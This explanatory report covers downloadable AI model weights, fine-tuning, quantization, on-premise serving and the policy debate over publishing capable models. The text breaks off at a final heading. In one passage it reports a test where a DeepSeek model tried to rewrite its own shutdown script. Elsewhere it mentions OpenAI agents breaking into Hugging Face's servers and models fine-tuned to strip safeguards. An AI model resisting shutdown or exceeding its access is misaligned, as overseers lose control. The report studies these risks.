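# Risks and benefits of downloadable model weights: fine-tuning, quantization and on-premise serving

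## What the holder of a model's weights can do

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published as files that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Most people instead use AI through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the model stays on the company's computers and users only send and receive text. A model available only through such a service is a closed model.

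Several developers, many of them Chinese, now publish frontier-adjacent models, which match what the best closed models could do some months earlier. A hospital can retrain one on its own notes without sending patient files outside the building, and a fraudster can use the same model without any company monitoring the use. People disagree sharply about whether developers should keep publishing models this capable, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a fairly concrete idea of what someone gets by downloading one.

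### What a download contains

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them together with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that could come next. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs an enormous quantity of text through the calculation, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. That is a fair description, but the weights are not a list of facts. The file has no entry for Paris and no rule about explosives, only numbers with a joint effect, so a developer cannot simply delete the entry for a dangerous piece of knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight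 AI Model Risk Management* that removing something a model has learned is difficult in practice.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a good example of what a downloader receives. A full copy on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Nearly all of that is weights, stored in 96 files of mostly about 17 gigabytes each. The other files are small: a licence, a seven-kilobyte configuration file that records the model's dimensions, some short programs that convert text and images into the numbers the model works on, and a long description with test results. The download does not include the training data or the training code.

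That absence separates open-weight models from open-source ones. Under the rules of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, an open-source AI system must come with its code, its parameters and enough information about its data for others to use, study, modify and share the system, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without data or code, the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone downstream. Someone who holds K3's weights can run the model, test it and change it, but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. Moonshot consistently writes "open weight" in its own materials, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki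 and colleagues, 2025) found that downloads of open-weight models overtook those of truly open-source ones in 2025, while disclosure of training data fell from 79.3% to 39%.

### One request, two routes

Someone who asks a closed service for help breaking into other people's computers first needs an account, perhaps with a payment card or proof of identity. An input filter, a separate program that looks for signs of harmful use, can then block the request. If the request passes, the main model may refuse because of its training, and an output filter checks any answer before the person sees it. The service logs the exchange, and staff or software may later notice that the account keeps returning to the same subject and ban it. Providers vary in how much of this they do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the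 company behind Claude, banned and reported accounts that had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

A person running a downloaded copy of a model doesn't need an account, and no one can ban them. Their requests go directly to the model, its answers come directly back, and any log is stored on their own disk. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which is useful to honest businesses, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

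Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the safeguards trained into them, but not the ones the provider runs around the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are simply gone, which is true of the second kind but not of the first in an unaltered download. The safeguards in the weights usually consist of a trained habit of refusing certain requests, and sometimes also a deliberate gap in knowledge. For example, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems on one cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Refusals and gaps may hold up less well against someone determined to undo them.

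Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters. A recent test gives a rough idea of how much difference this can make. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The filters reduced these attempts by more than two thirds, but the test concerned the model's own conduct, so the reduction may not carry over to human misuse. DeepSeek, a Chinese company and one of the best-known publishers of open weights, now needs separate approvals to offer a model as a hosted service and to publish its weights, under a policy of 3 December 2026. Previously, approval for the hosted service covered both.

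The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in a 2024 report on open weights that people also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell. But the provider of a closed model still has a chance to notice and respond. Safeguards also block legitimate work. When OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation as if it were an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

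Many people who use open-weight models never download them. When Willison wrote about K3's release, seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. These hosts can require accounts, keep logs and run filters, just as a closed provider can. But customers who dislike one host's rules can switch to another, or download the weights and run the model themselves.

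### Fine-tuning, quantization and on-premise serving

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Because the model already has general abilities, fine-tuning takes far less data, computing power and skill than building a model. Often the fine-tuner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside them. In the common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two long, thin tables, and only *B* and *A* are trained. For a square table 7,168 numbers on a side (the width of K3's layers), full fine-tuning would adjust about 51 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, whose thin tables are 16 numbers across, adjusts about 229,000, less than half a percent. The NTIA gives the benign example of teaching a model a language or a cultural setting that its original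 training text lacked. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Publishers mostly encourage fine-tuning. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that support for retraining Meta's latest open-weight model was available on the same day as the weights.

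Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only sixteen, so going from sixteen bits to four rounds every weight coarsely, yet models still work surprisingly well. K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits each and 1.4 at four. Moonshot trained the model to tolerate four-bit storage and published it that way, so the download is 1.56 terabytes, including some overhead. Quantization can determine whether a model fits on a machine that a university group or a criminal already owns. In the criminal's case, it also weakens one of the few remaining controls. Large models tend to run in commercial data centres, which the NTIA noted affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work, but a model small enough for a private machine doesn't need a data centre.

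On-premise serving means running the model on machines that the user's organisation controls. A serving program loads the weights into memory and answers requests from inside the network. Hardware makers compete to support this. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Huawei announced that the model would run on its chips. On a smaller scale, CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, but warns that serving a model at scale takes serious equipment and expertise. Hospitals and banks gain most obviously, because they don't have to send confidential records to the developer, and some of them face data residency rules about where data may go. Criminals can exploit the same privacy, since a gang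 that writes its scam messages on its own server leaves no trace with any provider.

### Who publishes these models

As of December 2026, the main publishers of downloadable weights are four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes Qwen), three American ones (Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) and France's Mistral. Some are closer to the frontier than others. In Moonshot's tests, its K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leading models at release, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

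Describing the size of these models takes two numbers, because they share a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary network every weight takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers hold many separate blocks of weights, the experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. K3's router picks 16 out of 896. Two shared experts and the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another work on every token. In all, about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time, a little under 4%. (The name misleads somewhat. Nobody assigns one expert to law and another to medicine. The split emerges in training and is mostly hard to interpret.)

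The number of active parameters determines how much computing each token takes, and so the speed and much of the running cost. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to stay accessible. A model can therefore be cheap to run but still need a lot of memory. These two numbers do not always describe a model fully. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses twice as many weights per token when generating output as when processing input, and keeps a further 196 billion parameters in a separate memory.

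Licences for downloadable models differ in what they allow. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone do nearly anything with a model, including sell access to it. A company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell K3.1 Pro as a hosted service. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes a threshold of the same size in Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open. These clauses protect the publisher's income from rival hosts, and they would hardly affect a hospital running the model for its own staff.

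| Model | Publisher | Total weights | Active per token | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | Own licence; large hosting businesses need an agreement | TechNode, Metro Libre |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | The Decoder |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | Own licence; large hosting businesses need an agreement | Meta, Financial Express |
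| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | Permissive | Blaze Media |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion, plus 196 billion of memory | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | DeepSeek mainly uses MIT | vLLM, ChinaTechNews |

Download counts give a rough sense of the scale. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads from its site over the past year at 41%, the largest of any country. In August it counted 2,045 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models since the start of the year, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's from the same count. The three billion in that headline is Alibaba's own figure, nearly 50% higher than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face counts only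 downloads from its own site, so it misses private copies and other platforms, including one that Alibaba runs.

Neither number is much of a guide to frontier-adjacent models, because most downloads are of models small enough for a laptop and far from the frontier. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. Downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are a better guide to the large models. Casper and colleagues put them at over three million a month.

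### Why nobody can recall a published model

People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer withdraws the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then used in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If the fault had been in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are downloadable, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies they already had.

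Removing a model's files from Hugging Face would help by making the model harder to find, but it would not end the copying. The copy of Kimi K3 described above belongs to a third party and was last updated on 27 July, the day of Willison's note on the release. Downloading all 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Some publishers give up control from the outset. Mistral, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it.

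This permanence often attracts lawful users. A hospital that has spent months checking one version of a model can keep exactly that version, and no supplier can change it or cut off access. The risk of losing access is real. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. The drawback is that safety fixes do not arrive automatically either. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety, states that nobody can roll back all existing copies or make sure that they all receive updates.

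A developer therefore cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas it can still publish a model it withheld needlessly, after losing some months of benefit. This is a reason for caution, but only to the extent that the model gives people something they did not already have.

### Marginal risk and uplift

Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk that would exist anyway. The baseline includes the risk from closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools such as search engines. The NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights. It must exceed the risk that smaller models and non-AI technology already pose. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from models already released, since no policy can withdraw those models.

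The first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure. The measure is sensible, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each add a little risk and look acceptable on their own, yet together add more than anyone would have approved in one step. The NTIA warned against treating marginal risk as permission to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

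Uplift is narrower than marginal risk and easier to measure. It is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it, and the cleanest way to measure it is to give the same task to two randomly chosen groups, only one of which has the model. It is easy to confuse uplift with marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices complete a dangerous task using a search engine, 25% with an open-weight model that is already available, and 30% with a new one. The new model's uplift over search is 20 percentage points, but its release adds only 5 points to the success rate of novices who could already have used the older model.

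To estimate marginal risk from those 5 points, an analyst would also need to know how many people would try and how much damage each success would do. Experiments on novices measure neither. The NTIA also observed that most research on what models can do uses models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release.

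## Three views on publishing capable models

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the marginal risk of publishing a near-frontier model, and people disagree about what developers and governments should do in the meantime. Some want developers to publish freely unless there is strong evidence of serious harm. Others want every sufficiently capable model to go through safety tests first. A few have written that developers should withhold a model past some level of danger while users can still remove its safeguards. None of the people quoted below wants to ban open weights altogether.

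The dispute escalated in July 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The following week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build K3. The accusation concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions that week, and that technology companies began to fear a broad crackdown on open weights.

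### Publish by default

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic still had not signed.

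Much of the letter is about cost and control. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and give routine work to a small specialised model instead of "paying frontier-model prices for every task". Because many companies can host and adapt the same model, developers, cloud providers and chipmakers face more competition. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of release decisions, cites Meta's estimate that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure at roughly half the cost of using GPT-4o.

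A customer that holds the weights also keeps control of its data and of whatever it has taught the model. The signatories write mainly about American companies, but the same argument applies at least as strongly to countries. Hindustan Times' editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* praises open weights for ending a dependency that lets one government "switch off national capability overnight". The brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5 makes that worry understandable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that the United States should make safer ones a national priority, because otherwise it will leave the field to China.

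The signatories argue that closed models weaken security because outsiders cannot inspect them, and because one breach or hidden fault can affect everyone when everyone relies on a handful of models. They say publishing the weights lets many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. They add that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate its break-in fits this claim well. But it is a single case, from a company that signed the letter, and Commey points out that nobody reported a matched comparison with closed models.

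The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. They don't explain how much evidence would be enough.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues for permitting powerful open-weight models by default and restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. It also argues for giving less weight to risk estimates that nobody has much confidence in, so a frightening forecast with little support may not justify a restriction, especially as other people can still prevent harm after a model is released. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make synthetic DNA can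 screen their customers.

The essay also argues that caution can harm people. If the best models stay closed, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Rules that look neutral can also fall harder on open developers, because a company can no longer comply with export controls, or limit its liability by banning a misbehaving user, once it has published its weights.

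Some of the essay's factual claims are out of date. In August 2025 it could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* described AI as very good at hacking, "maybe superhuman". The essay's rule about evidence still stands, but evidence that meets it is now easier to find. Under this rule, though, a government that waits for demonstrated harm will act after the weights have spread. As a partial remedy, which the essay would accept, governments could require outside evaluations before release and a written decision that takes account of the known risks.

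The US government took a similar position in 2024. President Biden had requested a study of open weights in an executive order, and that July the NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended no restriction on "currently available systems", but wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

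NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested watching the leading closed models for early warning, since open-weight models would probably match them within months or years. That was sensible, but the warning time is limited to the lag between closed and open-weight models. Companies and advocacy groups that commented on the report mostly put the lag at six to eighteen months. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, as Hedlin notes. A government that follows the report's advice now has to work much faster than NTIA may have expected.

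### Publish on conditions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's, a danger that does not depend on whether anyone publishes weights. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

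He does think open weights increase the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks, because publishers lose control of their models. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce that danger, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei proposed three measures instead. Two, tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, are meant to slow China down. The third is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. He welcomed proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation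 because biological weapons threaten it too. Shepard and Eastland report that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had also called for mandatory testing the week before.

He agrees with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He mainly disagrees with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects attackers to gain more, even if defenders have the same model. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing, making and distributing countermeasures to whole populations takes years even in the best case.

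Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should examine. Tests could measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population, so they could not settle his whole argument.

His proposal also has no rule for when an open-weight model does badly on the tests. Astral Codex Ten calls his support for models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous for this reason, noting that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If a bad result meant no release, mandatory testing could stop the publication of frontier models without a ban.

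*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that openness increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to sensitive health data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never exposes the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements would stay unpublished.

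They were responding to an inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's downloadable R1, updated that May, scored higher on general benchmarks. The authors acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. The comparison still shows why one company's caution may achieve little without common standards. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open weights altogether, an argument that supporters of openness might find persuasive.

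Amodei's call to test open and closed models equally could, in practice, produce much stricter limits on open weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with monitoring and refusals in place, but judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning. An open-weight model would therefore cross the same danger threshold at a lower level of capability, as measured on the day of release. This follows from what someone who downloads the weights can do with them.

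### Withhold models past a danger threshold

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) stated this view early and carefully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, writing that some highly capable models would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". They used "open-source" loosely, to cover any freely available model. More than twenty people signed the paper, with a note that authorship didn't imply agreement with every claim.

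The case for withholding capable models has three premises. Future models could enable extreme harm, such as new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Publishing such models would probably help attackers more than defenders. And developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, for example by releasing a model in stages or giving auditors special access. The case would be much weaker if publishing helped defenders more than attackers, or if the alternatives were poor substitutes.

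The second premise contradicts the letter's comparison with open-source software, and Seger and colleagues explain why they think the comparison fails. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can often fix it, and most users have good reason to install the fix. Flaws in AI models take more time and money to study and are seldom simple to fix. An attacker also has no reason to switch to a safer version. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't show that attackers gain more overall, because defenders can also use the model to protect other systems.

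The authors did not think the models of 2023 had reached the threshold, and they did not propose withholding models permanently. A model might become safe to publish once safeguards improved or society got better at coping with attacks. But they doubted that companies would withhold models voluntarily, and suggested that governments might need licensing, liability law or fines.

Some more recent statements of this view come from people who otherwise favour conditions. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that a model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all". *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that if a model materially helps people cause a catastrophe and its safeguards would not survive modification, intervening only after misuse may be too late. In that case, its author would accept stricter thresholds before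 release, but not the permanent enclosure of frontier models. AI Frontiers describes repeated bipartisan proposals in Congress to license only low-risk frontier models for open release.

Not everyone who fears advanced AI opposes open weights. Astral Codex Ten asked in August 2026 who leads the opposition, answered that "nobody's admitted to it", and found most AI safety organisations quietly neutral. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to stop frontier AI development completely but says this doesn't require a ban on open weights. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

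Some people expect large harms and still wouldn't campaign against publication. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author estimates that publishing them would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year on average, though few would die in most of the possible outcomes. The figure comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance of such a pandemic each year would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an extra chance of about 0.33%, or additional deaths from other attacks. The author calls the estimate very uncertain.

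The same author nevertheless thinks that publication would probably do more good than harm at that level of capability, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to prevent AI from escaping human control. This conclusion depends on the author's estimate of a roughly 30% chance of AI takeover, and on companies continuing to give outside researchers poor access to closed models. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-size weights and mostly worked with much smaller models. If that is right, developers could withhold the largest models without losing much of the benefit. The author expects publication to become harmful at a higher level of capability, for instance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by 50%.

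Astral Codex Ten makes a political case for waiting. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that even a small attack would provoke governments into acting. It admits that this could fail, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

Commey raises a different objection to withholding, which is that it delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. His analysis assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. After *t* years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λ*t*). Publishing today would therefore increase that group's expected capability at that date by

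*q* × e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminals, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication would have given the attackers 39% of the model's usefulness and the defenders 50%. Withholding would have cost the defenders more.

The result is different for opportunistic attackers. They have few other routes, so their rate is close to zero and they gain nearly the full value of the model. Withholding is therefore most useful against amateurs, who worry many biosecurity researchers, and least useful against foreign governments. However, Commey did not measure any of these rates, and a small delay for a dangerous group might still matter more than a large delay for a harmless one.

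### What the participants stand to gain

The letter's signatories have obvious interests in open weights. The Hindustan Times editorial points out that Meta's open models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that Nvidia will sell chips in more places if many small builders run their own models. OpenAI sells access to closed models but also publishes some weights. It signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of violating OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions reports that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed.

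Anthropic has the opposite interest because it earns its money from closed models, which compete with cheap downloadable ones. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. The Hindustan Times observes that all three of Amodei's measures favour companies that already own large amounts of computing power. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

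Commey models both temptations by assuming that a developer acting in its own interest maximises π − χ*J*, where π is its profit from a release policy, *J* is the total harm the policy causes, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. When χ is small, a company may publish too much, because publishing wins it users while other people suffer the harm from misuse. It may also publish too little, because closed access brings in subscriptions and it loses nothing when outside defenders lack the weights. Commercial interest is therefore a reason to check both sides' factual claims. Commercial interest explains less about Seger and colleagues, who mostly worked at universities and research institutes.

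### Where the views agree and where they part

All sides accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these risks alongside real benefits for research and for people with few resources. Even Seger and colleagues thought that openness had done substantially more good than harm up to 2023. Evaluating the most capable models before release also has wide support, though the letter doesn't ask governments to require it. Amodei and the signatories both want targeted legal measures against improper distillation.

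They part over what to do when the evidence is incomplete, which is partly a question of values. Someone who cares most about avoiding an irreversible disaster will accept more unnecessary restrictions than someone who fears dependence on a few companies. But the facts matter a great deal as well. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in some of them. With the widest range of assumptions, open weights with default safeguards won 33.4% of the time and controlled access 32.3%. Eight questions of fact would do most to narrow the disagreement:

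1. How much does an organisation gain by fine-tuning a model on its own data? If a closed model with good instructions does nearly as well, the letter's argument about adaptation loses much of its force.
2. How much capability fits on affordable hardware? Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, far beyond most small hospitals and most criminals. Smaller models would widen access for both.
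3. Does keeping data in-house require holding the weights? A closed provider might be able to satisfy the same privacy rules.
4. Do modified copies stay as safe as the original? If ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident, tests before release will say little about the copies that people actually use.
5. Can safeguards survive in published weights? The case for withholding assumes that they can't yet. Amodei mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts.
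6. How much dangerous capability does a published model add to what people could already do? This matters most for biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage.
7. What have attackers and defenders done with the open-weight models already available? The letter's claim about defence needs evidence that defenders use these models to prevent damage, beyond merely having access to them.
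8. Which conditions on release can work? A testing rule in one country may only delay publication by a few months if a developer elsewhere releases a similar model.

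## What fine-tuning on one's own data gains

A hospital with about a thousand labelled cases can often fine-tune a small open-weight model to match or slightly beat a much larger closed model that is given only instructions. This works best on narrow tasks, such as assigning a triage level or identifying which country's law governs a contract. On broader tasks, such as diagnosis, the closed model usually still performs better. The gain is a reason to publish weights only if the hospital couldn't get it another way, such as by writing better instructions or paying the closed model's provider to fine-tune that model.

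### How a model learns a narrow task

Most organisations use supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model on examples of the right answer. An emergency department might collect its nurses' notes together with the triage level each patient received. For each note, the training program calculates how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. For an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, it tries to maximise

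Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer and the sum runs over all its tokens. The program repeats this for every example.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A score contains much less information than a written answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from 2025, used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt (right or wrong), the model had only about 320,000 bits to learn from.

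### LoRA and QLoRA

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. The full formula for their adapter, with a scaling factor that the short version *W* + *BA* leaves out, is

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. At rank *r* = 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as *W*. Their product is also 4,096 by 4,096, so it can change every weight in *W*, but only through combinations of 16 basic patterns.

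*B* starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The constant *α* sets how strongly the adapter acts. Dividing it by *r* keeps the early changes about the same size at any rank, so the fine-tuner doesn't have to readjust other settings when trying a larger adapter. With the common choice of *α* = 32, a rank of 16 doubles *BA*.

Full fine-tuning needs memory for the weights and for several extra numbers per weight to track how to adjust it. LoRA needs those extra numbers only for the adapter. Hu and colleagues used it to cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A small adapter took up 35 megabytes, so a company could store the model and a hundred adapters in about 354 gigabytes, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. After training, the user can permanently add the adapter into *W*, and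 the model then runs as fast as before.

LoRA also needs less computation. For each token, full fine-tuning of an *N*-by-*N* table takes about 3*N*² multiplications: *N*² to calculate the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and *N*² to work out how *W* should change. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6*Nr* for the adapter. In the example above, this reduces the total by about a third, from 50.3 million to 33.9 million.

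*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory further by quantizing the fixed weights to four bits while keeping the adapters at sixteen. The program expands each table of weights to sixteen bits when the calculation needs it. Errors pass back through the fixed weights to the adapters, the only part that changes. With this method, a model with 65 billion weights could be fine-tuned on a single 48-gigabyte chip with no measured loss of quality, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 gigabytes.

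Thinking Machines Lab tested when adapters do as well as full fine-tuning, using Llama and Qwen models and adapter ranks from 1 to 512. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as they covered every layer. Adapters only on the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, did worse even with the same number of trained weights. Learning also slowed when a dataset was too large for the adapter. In reinforcement learning, rank 1 was enough. This fits the adapter's capacity, since a rank-1 adapter for a Llama model with eight billion weights has about three million numbers to store the 320,000 bits of information from training.

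### Fine-tuned models against prompted closed ones

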